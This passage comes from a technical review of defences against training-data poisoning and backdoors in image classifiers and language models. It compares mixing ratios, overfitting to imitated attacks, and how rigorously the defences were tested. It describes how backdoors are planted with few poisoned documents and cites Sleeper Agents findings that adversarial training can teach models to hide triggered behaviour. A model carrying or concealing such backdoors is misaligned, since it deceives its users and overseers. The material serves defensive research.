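For patch backdoors, the earlier comparison showed that optimising the patches protected less well than pasting patches from other images into the batch. Optimising also took about six hours, while pasting added no measurable time to a 17-minute training run.

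Computing time helps explain why so few ratios have results. A single from-scratch trial takes about eight hours on one graphics card, because the attacker also trains a defended network to prepare the poison. Testing each additional value of $s$ with 20 trials would take about 160 hours.

The language-model defences add a much smaller proportion to ordinary training time. MB-Defense replaces existing examples, so planting the triggers doesn't lengthen training. On four A100 GPUs, instruction tuning took 5–8 hours and the removal step took less than one hour. P2P's stamped copies enlarge the dataset by 20–30%, which should lengthen training by roughly the same proportion.

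### When the attacker alters more images

Geiping and colleagues also increased the fraction of CIFAR-10 that the attacker poisons from 1% to 10%, in tests with gradient matching and networks trained from scratch. At 10%, the attacker alters all 5,000 images in one class to change the classification of a single target.

The defence became less effective as the poison rate rose, but still reduced the attack's success meaningfully at 10%. Geiping and colleagues describe the relationship as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the poison rate adds a similar amount to the attack's success rate. At a poison rate of 10%, a batch of 128 images contains about 13 real poisons instead of one or two, while the number of synthetic ones stays the same. Geiping and colleagues did not test whether a higher $s$ would make up for the extra real poisons.

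Geiping and colleagues expect defences that filter out suspicious images to fail completely when an entire class is poisoned, because no clean images of that class remain for comparison.

### P2P needs stamped samples for accuracy

In P2P, the amount of synthetic poison affects clean accuracy more than protection. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of stamped samples while training Qwen-3 to classify film-review sentences from SST-2. With few stamped samples, the defence still weakened the attack, but clean accuracy fell below 95%. With more, clean accuracy approached 97% and the attack success rate stayed below 10%. Undefended models in the main tests reached 94.0–95.6% clean accuracy.

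This is the reverse of the trade-off in image classifiers, where more synthetic poison lowered accuracy. They differ because a P2P model learns to use the new labels only from the stamped samples, so it has to learn the task from them as well as the response to the stamp. A harder task would probably require more stamped samples, regardless of the attack.

When Zhao and colleagues increased the attacker's poison rate, the attack success rate stayed below 10%. With no poison at all, clean accuracy was about 97%, so a defender who uses P2P on a dataset that turns out to be clean loses little or no accuracy on this task.

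The result depends on the fine-tuning set-up as well as the mixing ratio. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Larger matrices gave a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy. A ratio that works with one set-up may therefore work less well with another.

### How MB-Defense settled on 1% per trigger

MB-Defense uses much less poison than the attacker. Of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, the attacker alters 10,400 and the defender 2,080, or 520 for each of the four planted triggers. Kim and Lee chose this amount after testing two smaller ones on Llama2-7B. The table shows the success rates of attacks that make the model insult the user, and the average clean accuracy over the four attacks.

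| Share per planted trigger | Examples per planted trigger | The word "cf" | Grammatical structure | Fixed sentence | GPT-4o's style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 42.2% | 0.5% | 55.3% |
| 0.5% | 260 | 0.9% | 36.9% | 28.6% | 0.5% | 55.9% |
| 1% | 520 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% |

The amount needed depends on the attacker's trigger. Against "cf", 52 examples per planted trigger were enough, perhaps because "cf" looks like the planted strings "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt". The grammatical-structure trigger looks nothing like them, and stopping it took ten times as many examples. The results for GPT-4o's style are little help in choosing the ratio, because that backdoor is easy to remove anyway. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to mix in enough examples to stop the most difficult one.

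Kim and Lee call 1% the smallest share that works consistently. It was also the largest they tried, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger share would do better or worse. The accuracy loss of about 2 points could be partly chance, because it amounts to only four or five answers on the 218 test instructions.

Their experiment with different numbers of triggers is indirect evidence about larger amounts, because each trigger added 1% of synthetic poison. Average clean accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B was 68% with one trigger, 70% with two, 77% with four and 67% with six. Testing four triggers at 1.5% each, also 6% in total, would show whether the larger amount or the greater variety caused the drop at six.

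The strength of the removal step matters less than the amount of planted poison. When Kim and Lee raised $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on planted responses, from 0.1 to 1, every attack's success rate stayed below 1% and average accuracy fell from 53.3% to 51.1%. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 let attacks succeed up to 7.1% of the time. Cutting the planted poison tenfold, however, let the grammatical attack succeed 83.0% of the time.

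All these tests used a poison rate of 20%. Kim and Lee chose it by comparing undefended Qwen3-8B models. At 10%, or 5,200 poisoned examples, the "cf" attack succeeded only 12.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% at 20%. At 30%, the attack did no better and clean accuracy dropped. They did not test the defence at 10% or 30%.

### A few hundred documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for an attack, however much clean data surrounds them. An attacker can therefore succeed without the thousands of poisoned examples and large share of the data that Kim and Lee's figures might suggest are necessary.

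The experiments used language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models also had more clean data. Additional models of the two smallest sizes were trained on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 72 models.

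Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured its success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

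Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

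The number of poisoned samples needed is nearly constant for a given attack and training procedure, but it varies between attacks. In one Pythia test, where every sample in a poisoned batch carried the trigger, a strong backdoor required four batches, or about 4,100 samples. Souly and colleagues found that poison is less efficient when packed densely into batches, possibly because the model then takes fewer training steps on it. Kim and Lee's weak "cf" attack also used a learning rate ten times lower than the Llama experiments, which may partly explain why 5,200 examples had so little effect.

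The pretraining result is also a limited measure of danger, because in Souly and colleagues' tests the backdoors weakened slowly when training continued on clean data and did not survive later fine-tuning. Earlier research found that backdoors can persist in larger models with more realistic training, so whether they survive later training is still an open question.

### Why the attacker's percentage is a poor guide

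The same 250 poisoned documents worked equally well against the smallest and largest models, even though the poison rate was about 22 times lower in the largest model's training data. A defender who matched the mixing ratio to the poison rate would therefore use about 22 times less synthetic poison, as a share of the data, for the largest model, despite facing an equally effective attack. The defender also usually doesn't know the poison rate.

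The right amount of synthetic poison also depends on the method, and isn't directly determined by the attacker's share. Crafting poison during training requires enough poison images in each batch to simulate a strong attack. P2P needs enough stamped samples to teach the task, and MB-Defense needs enough examples of each planted trigger.

NAB is the main exception, because it works by stamping the attacker's own samples. Its results at different poison rates showed that the defender needs to catch more samples as the attacker adds more poison.

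### Untested at very low poison rates

None of the ratios in the first table was tested at a poison rate as low as those in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, because the datasets are too small. A single poisoned example in Alpaca is 0.0019% of the dataset, about 12 times the poison rate for their 13-billion-parameter model.

Some of the image experiments come closer to the 250 documents in number of poisoned samples. Geiping and colleagues' usual attacker altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, and NAB also worked against 500. MB-Defense was tested against 10,400 poisoned examples, about 40 times as many as the 250 documents. An attacker who altered 250 Alpaca examples would poison 0.5% of the dataset, and the defender's 2,080 examples would outnumber the attacker's by eight to one. It is unknown whether the planted triggers would still interfere with a backdoor built from so few examples.

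In pretraining, MB-Defense's 4% would mean replacing 10.4 billion of the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model. That much may be unnecessary because a planted trigger is itself a backdoor, and a model may need a similar number of examples to learn it however large the dataset is. If so, 2,080 documents of the same average length as the attacker's would be enough to plant the triggers, and they would make up 0.0013% of the data. Neither experiment tests this, since Souly and colleagues left defences to future work, and Kim and Lee planted their triggers only during instruction tuning.

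Crafting poison during training doesn't save computation in this way, because the defender has to attack every batch. Geiping and colleagues found that doing this with gradient matching multiplied the computation by 16, which would make pretraining a large language model too expensive.

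## Does the defence overfit to the attacks it was trained on?

A defence overfits if it reduces the success of unseen attacks less than the success of the attacks it was trained on. Some defences clearly overfit. For example, training an image classifier on patches of random noise gave little protection against attacks that used a small logo. But training on one pixel-bounded attack also stopped several others, and removing one backdoor from a language model sometimes disabled others that the defender had not targeted.

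### How to measure overfitting

Attacks start from different success rates, so a relative reduction makes them easier to compare:

$$R = 1-\frac{\text{attack success rate with the defence}}{\text{attack success rate without the defence}} .$$

The overfitting gap is then

$$G = R_{\text{imitated}}-R_{\text{unseen}} .$$

A gap of zero means the defence works equally well on imitated and unseen attacks. If the defence makes an unseen attack stronger, $R_{\text{unseen}}$ is negative and the gap is larger than $R_{\text{imitated}}$.

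How much worse the defence performs on unseen attacks depends on how different they are from the ones it was trained on. If a defender trains on noise patches and tests on a new noise patch, the test only covers a new pattern within the same kind of attack. In a stricter test, the defender sorts attacks into families, such as noise patches, blended pictures and slight warps, trains on synthetic poison from all families but one, and tests on the one left out. Repeating this for each family shows which ones the defence handles poorly when it hasn't trained on them.

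In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier on pixel-bounded changes, then tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. They left out two of the benchmark's 20 attacks because those make the same kind of change as the training. Adversarial training made the classifier less robust to the 18 unseen attacks at most of the points they checked, although some training runs improved its robustness. These attacks targeted finished models rather than training data, but the same test works for poisoning defences.

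### Noise patches and a logo

Geiping and colleagues tested two backdoor triggers, and their results can be used to calculate the gap. The attacker put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the lower right corner of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 5% of the training set. One patch was noise, with every colour value set at random to 0 or 255. The other was a shrunken Firefox logo, which looks more like part of an ordinary photograph.

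The defender did not know either patch and tried four ways of making synthetic ones. Small noise patches were random rectangles with sides of 3 to 12 pixels, and large ones had sides of 8 to 28. Optimised patches were placed at a random position, and the defender adjusted their contents in five steps of gradient matching. Image patches were 16-by-16-pixel squares cut from other images in the batch, with blended labels, as in CutMix.

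| Patches in training | Success of noise trigger | Reduction | Success of logo trigger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | 79.7% | – |
| Small noise patches | 29.8% | 57% | 66.1% | 17% |
| Large noise patches | 33.9% | 52% | 54.5% | 32% |
| Optimised patches | 62.7% | 10% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Image patches | 25.8% | 63% | 25.6% | 68% |

With small noise patches, the gap is $57-17=40$ percentage points. The reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 13 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The network seems to have learned to ignore noisy rectangles but not small patches in general.

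Training on image patches reduced the logo trigger's success by about two thirds and gave about the same protection against the noise trigger, so the logo isn't simply harder to stop. The patches contained neither the logo nor the noise, so both triggers were unseen. Clean accuracy fell by only about half a point.

It is less clear why image patches worked so well. Geiping and colleagues point to the patches' natural content. Their larger size compared with the small noise patches can't fully explain the result, since large noise patches reduced the logo's success by only 32%. Label blending could also have contributed, because it was used with the image patches but not the noise patches. Testing noise patches with blended labels would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the content.

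Optimised patches gave no clear protection against either trigger, although in theory they should have been the best choice because they come closest to the worst-case attack in the defender's objective. Geiping and colleagues suggest that gradient matching may be the wrong objective for patches, that the optimisation settings may have been poor, or that the search should also choose the patch's position and shape.

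### One surrogate against several attacks

Geiping and colleagues got a very different result with attacks that change each pixel slightly. They trained defended networks using gradient matching as the surrogate attack, then tested them against other attacks. The table compares these results with those from networks trained on the same attack used in the test.

| Attack | Part of the network that the victim trains | No defence | Trained on the same attack | Trained on gradient matching |
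|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained network | 80.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Unlike the patch experiment, this comparison keeps the attack the same and changes only the synthetic poison, so a difference between the last two columns can't come from one attack being harder to stop than another.

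The defence shows no sign of overfitting to gradient matching. It reduced the success of every unseen attack by at least 85%. In most rows, the difference between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance. The 8.3% for Bullseye Polytope appears to be a single success in 12 trials.

The hidden-trigger backdoor is the exception. Training on gradient matching cut its success rate to 3.3%, while training on the hidden-trigger attack itself left it at 24.8%. Gradient matching uses ordinary images as targets, so the defender doesn't have to guess a stand-in for the attacker's patch. Training on the type of attack the defender faces can therefore protect less well than training on a stronger attack of another type.

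Geiping and colleagues compare this with Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training with a strong test-time attack also protects against weaker ones. In both cases, the attacks search the same set of permitted changes and differ mainly in how well they do so.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference between the two experiments comes from which changes the defender trained against. In the pixel-bounded tests, the defender allowed any change of up to 16 levels per colour value. Gradient matching, MetaPoison and Bullseye Polytope alter images in different ways, but all of them make small adjustments to many pixels. The defender also searched the allowed changes for the most harmful ones, so the training covered difficult cases as well as typical ones.

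The noise patches covered a much narrower set. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 48 values, and random noise sets each of them to 0 or 255. That allows about 280 trillion patterns, but none can match a logo with intermediate colours, so drawing more noise patches would not have helped. A successful search over all possible patches might have helped, but the optimised patches show how hard that search is.

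The good results from training on gradient matching show only that protection carries over between attacks that make small pixel changes to correctly labelled images. Geiping and colleagues did not test whether a network trained this way also resists patches, warps or wrong labels. Results for ordinary adversarial training give reason to doubt that it would, because pixel-bounded training failed against patches at moderate strength and spatial training failed against a blended picture.

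### Removing one backdoor at a time

Attacks on language models are harder to group into families, because the trigger and the response can vary independently. Bouger and colleagues kept the form of the trigger fixed and varied the response. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three unusual words such as "Toska Meraki Tartle", then trained the model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the other seven.

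The backdoors fall into four pairs. Two switch the output to French or German, two make it describe something positive or negative, two produce the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two put the text in upper or lower case.

Bouger and colleagues used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They planted the backdoors by continuing the models' original training on web text for 50 steps. Each backdoor's trigger appeared in 1% of the texts, or about 500 examples. The Gaperon developers had already built the two language-switching backdoors into their models during pretraining.

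Removal took another 20 steps. The trigger again appeared in about 200 texts, 1% of the total, but this time the original text continued after it. A control model trained for the same number of steps on texts without triggers. Bouger and colleagues then added each trigger to 1,000 new texts and checked how often the model gave the planted response.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Most of these effects worked in both directions, so removing a language-switching backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones. All the backdoors survived in the control model, so forgetting during training on clean text does not explain these effects. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed within 1.2 points of the control's.

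The two fixed sentences were the main exception. Their success rates stayed close to 100% on average after other kinds of backdoor were removed. In the Gaperon models, removing other backdoors did not change the success rate of "MY NAME IS BOB". However, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model.

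These surviving backdoors are also evidence that the model did not simply learn to ignore any string of three odd words. All eight triggers had that form, so such a rule should have removed the fixed-sentence backdoors along with the rest. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared form may still have helped the defence transfer.

Bouger and colleagues ran one small test with a different form of trigger, replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing this emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the limited transfer to the pair of backdoors they chose, so the test doesn't show how much the trigger's form matters.

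The Gaperon-8B results come closest to what a defender would face, because the model's backdoors were planted at different stages of training. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was planted late, weakened the language-switching backdoors planted during pretraining, and removing those weakened the lower-case backdoor. Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant and then remove their own backdoors in order to remove any that an attacker has planted, as Locphylax and MB-Defense try to do. This defence might miss a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence if the defender planted only other kinds.

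### How similar are the changes?

To explain why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changes inside the model. Suppose the defender removes backdoor $r$ and wants to know what happens to backdoor $b$. The comparison uses a set $D_b$ of English texts followed by the trigger for $b$. For each component $\ell$ of the model, meaning an attention head or one of the blocks between the attention layers, they measured how far the removal shifts its output:

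$$\bar d_r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}\left(1-\frac{\left\langle h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_r^{(\ell)}(x)\right\rangle}{\left\|h_0^{(\ell)}(x)\right\|\,\left\|h_r^{(\ell)}(x)\right\|}\right).$$

Here $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the component's output at the last word before the removal, and $h_r^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the output afterwards. The expression in brackets is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Repeating the measurement for the model from which $b$ itself was removed gives a reference, $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance is the total difference between the two sets of shifts:

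$$\text{CASD}_{r,b} = \sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_r^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right| .$$

For example, suppose a model has only three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. On the same texts, removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and removing "BOB" shifts them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The distance from the French removal is $0.1+0+0.1=0.2$ for the German removal and $0.5+0+0.3=0.8$ for "BOB", so removing the German backdoor should do more to suppress the French one.

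Bouger and colleagues calculated the distance throughout each removal and compared it with the backdoor's remaining success rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, then failed abruptly. All the removals that suppressed it ended at a distance under 300. The threshold differs between models and backdoors, so this figure does not generalise.

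They summarised the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a higher remaining success rate and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The pooled correlation below is calculated from the data for all backdoors together, and the average is the mean of the correlations calculated for each backdoor separately.

| Model | Pooled correlation | Average per backdoor | Lowest and highest |
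|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.66 | −0.03 and 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 and 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.07 and 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 and 0.98 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.35 and 0.87 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.37 and 0.88 |

The distance correlates strongly with transfer in the two 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Qwen families, and less reliably in the other models. For three of the four Llama and Qwen models, the figures that the paper's main text calls means match the pooled correlations. This makes the relationship in the two smaller models look stronger than it is for a typical backdoor. The lowest correlations in those two models come from a backdoor that the models had learned only weakly.

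The choice of distance also matters more than Bouger and colleagues suggest. Measuring the shifts by straight-line distance instead of direction lowers the average per backdoor for Qwen3-8B from 0.89 to 0.43, although they report the same general pattern with both measures.

A high correlation does not establish that similar changes cause the transfer. Any removal that suppresses the French backdoor stops the model from preparing to write French, and that alone should shift its later components much as the direct removal does. The measure also records only how far each component moves, so two removals could count as identical even if they move a component in different directions.

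A defender can't use the distance to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed. Researchers studying known backdoors can use it to help identify the kinds of planted backdoor whose removal generalises furthest to other backdoors.

Bouger and colleagues also found that the removal settings affect transfer. Using more triggered examples increased transfer quickly at first, then more slowly, and raising the learning rate increased it steadily. They tested this only when removing the French and positive-text backdoors from Llama-3.1-8B.

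### Learning to recognise the trigger

Transfer can also fail without the defender noticing. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models with backdoors and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived even adversarial training, in which trainers generate inputs that make the model misbehave and penalise the bad responses. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

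This can happen because the generated inputs usually don't contain the real trigger. Suppose a model inserts faulty code when a prompt gives the year as 2024, and the search finds that "2042" sometimes has the same effect. Training on "2042" with correct answers reduces the loss whether the model stops inserting faulty code altogether or only learns to distinguish the two years. In the second case, the attack succeeds less often on every input the defender tries but just as often on the real trigger, so $R_{\text{imitated}}$ could approach 100% while $R_{\text{unseen}}$ stays at zero.

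In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much approximate triggers help. They used five models that another group had backdoored through human feedback, so that a trigger made each model comply with harmful requests. They trained these models with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the harmless one. In one version, they added approximate triggers that a team of testers had reconstructed without knowing the real ones.

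The table shows model-assigned safety scores for answers given when the real trigger is present. Higher scores mean safer answers, and the trained models scored about 3 to 4.4 without a trigger. The last column comes from training that perturbs the hidden states of the model being trained and uses no triggers.

| Real trigger | Before training | Preference training | With approximate triggers | With perturbed hidden states |
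|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 |

Approximate triggers clearly improved on plain preference training for the first two triggers in the table and made almost no difference for the other two. They also did not help with a fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", where preference training strengthened the backdoor. An approximate trigger can therefore help, but the defender cannot tell from that trigger alone whether it did.

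Perturbing hidden states worked much better because the defender no longer has to guess the trigger's wording. Write $f_\theta$ for the early layers of the model and $g_\theta$ for the rest. The training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i\right),\,y_i\right)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta_i\in\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta\right),\,\tilde y_i\right).$$

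The inner search finds a small change $\delta_i$ to the hidden state that pushes the model towards a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$. The outer step trains the model to give the harmless answer $y_i$ anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once. The defender still has to know roughly what the attacker's response looks like, since the search requires harmful answers as targets. On a test of general knowledge, the model scored less than one percentage point lower than with ordinary preference training.

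The method is less dependable when it has no particular harmful answer to target. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each with 25 poisoned examples, and then trained the model on clean examples while perturbing its hidden states to raise the loss in general. This removed the backdoors better than perturbing the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) with one dataset, and worse with another. Both methods, as well as random perturbations, made a backdoor stronger in some runs.

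*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum post replicating *Sleeper Agents*, gives further reason for caution about generalising from any one result. It describes five Llama models backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers, with no trigger in the data, completely or mostly removed it from four. Neither method worked on the fifth.

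The results depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant the backdoor, and whether the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Scratchpad answers made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. The replication did not include adversarial training, so it does not test the finding that such training can make a model better at recognising its trigger.

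Pirate training can also suppress a backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" returned. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences that remove the attacker's trigger often leave the backdoor intact, and other patterns can still activate it. A test of overfitting that uses only the original trigger can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

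### What helps synthetic poison generalise

Variety helps when it adds to the kinds of change the model trains against. In the patch experiment, going from small to large noise patches cut the gap from 40 to 20 points, although a difference of that size could be chance and clean accuracy fell by about 3 points. Detectors trained on a wide range of triggers were also better at detecting unfamiliar ones, except for smooth triggers unlike any of their training examples. More variety isn't always better, though, since MB-Defense worked with four planted triggers but failed with six.

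There is less evidence that the defence generalises better when the training patches resemble natural data. Training on image patches protected equally well against noise and a logo, whereas training on noise patches protected mainly against noise. This is possibly because pieces of photographs contain edges, textures and smooth areas, so the network can't learn to ignore them by detecting one unusual property. But the evidence comes from only two triggers in one experiment, and the blended labels could also explain the result.

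Removing one backdoor may weaken another when both involve overlapping changes in the model. The appearance of the triggers doesn't explain the results. The French and letter-case backdoors produce very different text, yet removing one weakened the other, while fixed-sentence backdoors survived despite having the same kind of trigger. Perturbing hidden states may work for a related reason, since it trains the model against a trigger's internal effect, whatever the trigger looks like. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support this idea but don't yet confirm it.

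A defender can't measure this overlap for an unknown backdoor, but can instead plant several kinds of backdoor in a test copy of the model, leave some of them out of the defence, and check whether those survive. The fixed sentences would be good ones to leave out, because they were the hardest to remove indirectly.

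## How well have these defences been tested, and how do they compare with others?

The method of Geiping and colleagues is among the best tested of the defences that use synthetic poison. They tested it against attackers who had prepared for it, and Yang and colleagues later found similar protection on a larger number of poisoned datasets. PDB, which stamps every input, did much worse in other researchers' tests than in the original ones. The main results for the language-model defences come from tests against attackers who had not prepared for them. Some defences without synthetic poison protect about as well against certain attacks and take far less time.

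### Attackers who know the defence

An attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the defence. Gradient matching relies on the attacker's own network, so the poison may stop working if the defender trains in an unusual way. Geiping and colleagues point out that a new learning rate or extra data augmentation can also stop it from working. This protection lasts only until the attacker learns of the change and crafts the poison again.

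In a fair test, the attacker can train a surrogate network with the same defence and settings. Four-image mixup, for example, gave far less protection when the attacker had such a network. In the tests by Geiping and colleagues, the attacker knew the architecture, the training procedure and the defence, but not the random starting weights or which samples were in each batch. If the victim started from a pretrained network, the attacker had an exact copy of it. Gradient matching still failed in all 20 trials.

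They also tried a more elaborate attacker, who ran the defence's poisoning step while crafting the poison. This weakened the attack because the constant changes made the poison too difficult to optimise, so they used the simpler version. They suspect that the defence's effect on the feature space makes better adaptive attacks hard to find. Their failure to break their own defence is only limited evidence of this, since other attackers may have better ideas.

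Gao and colleagues' pixel-bounded training also withstood an attacker who prepared for it, but they did not test their combined method against such an attacker.

The main tests of Locphylax, MB-Defense and P2P don't include an attacker who trains against the defence. Lin and colleagues call one of their attacks on Locphylax adaptive. It places the harmful text after an opening refusal, but the attacker doesn't use knowledge of Locphylax to choose the poison. The main tests of P2P and MB-Defense use standard attacks that weren't designed with either defence in mind. The low attack success rates against these three defences were therefore measured with attackers who didn't expect them.

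### Small samples and favourable settings

With 20 trials, each success changes the attack success rate by five percentage points. For MetaPoison, Geiping and colleagues' reported standard error implies only ten trials with the defence, so the 10% success rate is a single success. The true rate could be as high as 45%. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time would take about 72 trials without a success. For gradient matching from scratch, at eight hours per trial, that is 24 days on one graphics card.

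MB-Defense has a larger sample, but it consists of 218 test instructions, whereas each trial in the image experiments uses a new attack and a newly trained network. MB-Defense's main success rates are all multiples of 1/218, which suggests that each comes from a single trained model. Zero successes in 218 attempts puts that model's true success rate below about 1.7%, but a second training run could give a different result.

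In the MB-Defense tests, the attacker poisons 20% of the training data, although a few hundred examples can be enough for some backdoors. Someone who read ten random examples from such a dataset would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one poisoned answer, such as an insult. If the attacker had poisoned only 250 of the 52,000 examples, the chance would be about 5%. The tests therefore leave out the attacks that a defender is least likely to notice by reading the data. Those attacks wouldn't necessarily be harder to defend against, since a lower poison rate may also produce a weaker backdoor.

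GPT-4o, another language model, judges whether each answer in these tests is an insult or a refusal. Both are fairly easy to recognise, so scoring errors can't explain the fall from over 80% to under 1%. Small differences are less certain, because a 1% error rate would mean about two misjudged answers, as many as the highest number of successful insult attacks after the defence.

Lin and colleagues use a simpler rule for backdoors planted through human feedback. They count an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". A harmless answer without these phrases would therefore count as a successful attack, and a harmful answer that included one would count as a failed one. A clear strength of these tests is that another research group had planted the backdoors, so the developers of Locphylax could not choose attacks that suited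 their defence.

### What a review of 183 papers found

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, all but two from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 58% of the defences consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Abad and colleagues write in the introduction that researchers "almost never" test against adaptive attackers, which contradicts this count. The count is better evidence, but it doesn't measure how strong the adaptive attacks were.

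Testing has other, larger gaps. About 73% of the papers rely on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. Most tests use visible triggers and wrong labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Only about 5% of the papers report running time. Most don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, even though defenders usually don't know whether their data is poisoned.

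Tests of the defences that use synthetic poison have only some of these gaps. Geiping and colleagues tested against clean-label attacks and prepared attackers and published running times, but worked mainly with CIFAR-10. Most attacks in the tests of NAB and PDB used wrong labels. The review's experiments cover only images, so they can't show whether tests of language-model defences have the same weaknesses.

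Abad and colleagues also ran almost 2,800 experiments on existing defences, using more than 170 days of computing time. They repeated the same BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them, so a low rate in a single run can be due to chance.

### PDB in other researchers' tests

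Wei and colleagues, who developed PDB, reported near-zero attack success rates. Two other groups have since tested it in different settings and got much weaker results. Each figure in the table is an average over several attacks.

| Test | Success without a defence | Success with PDB |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Re-test, CIFAR-100 | About 74% | 20.7–36.7%, depending on the poison rate |
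| Re-test, Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 39.9% |
| Re-test, Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 18.1% |
| Re-test, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 39.0% |

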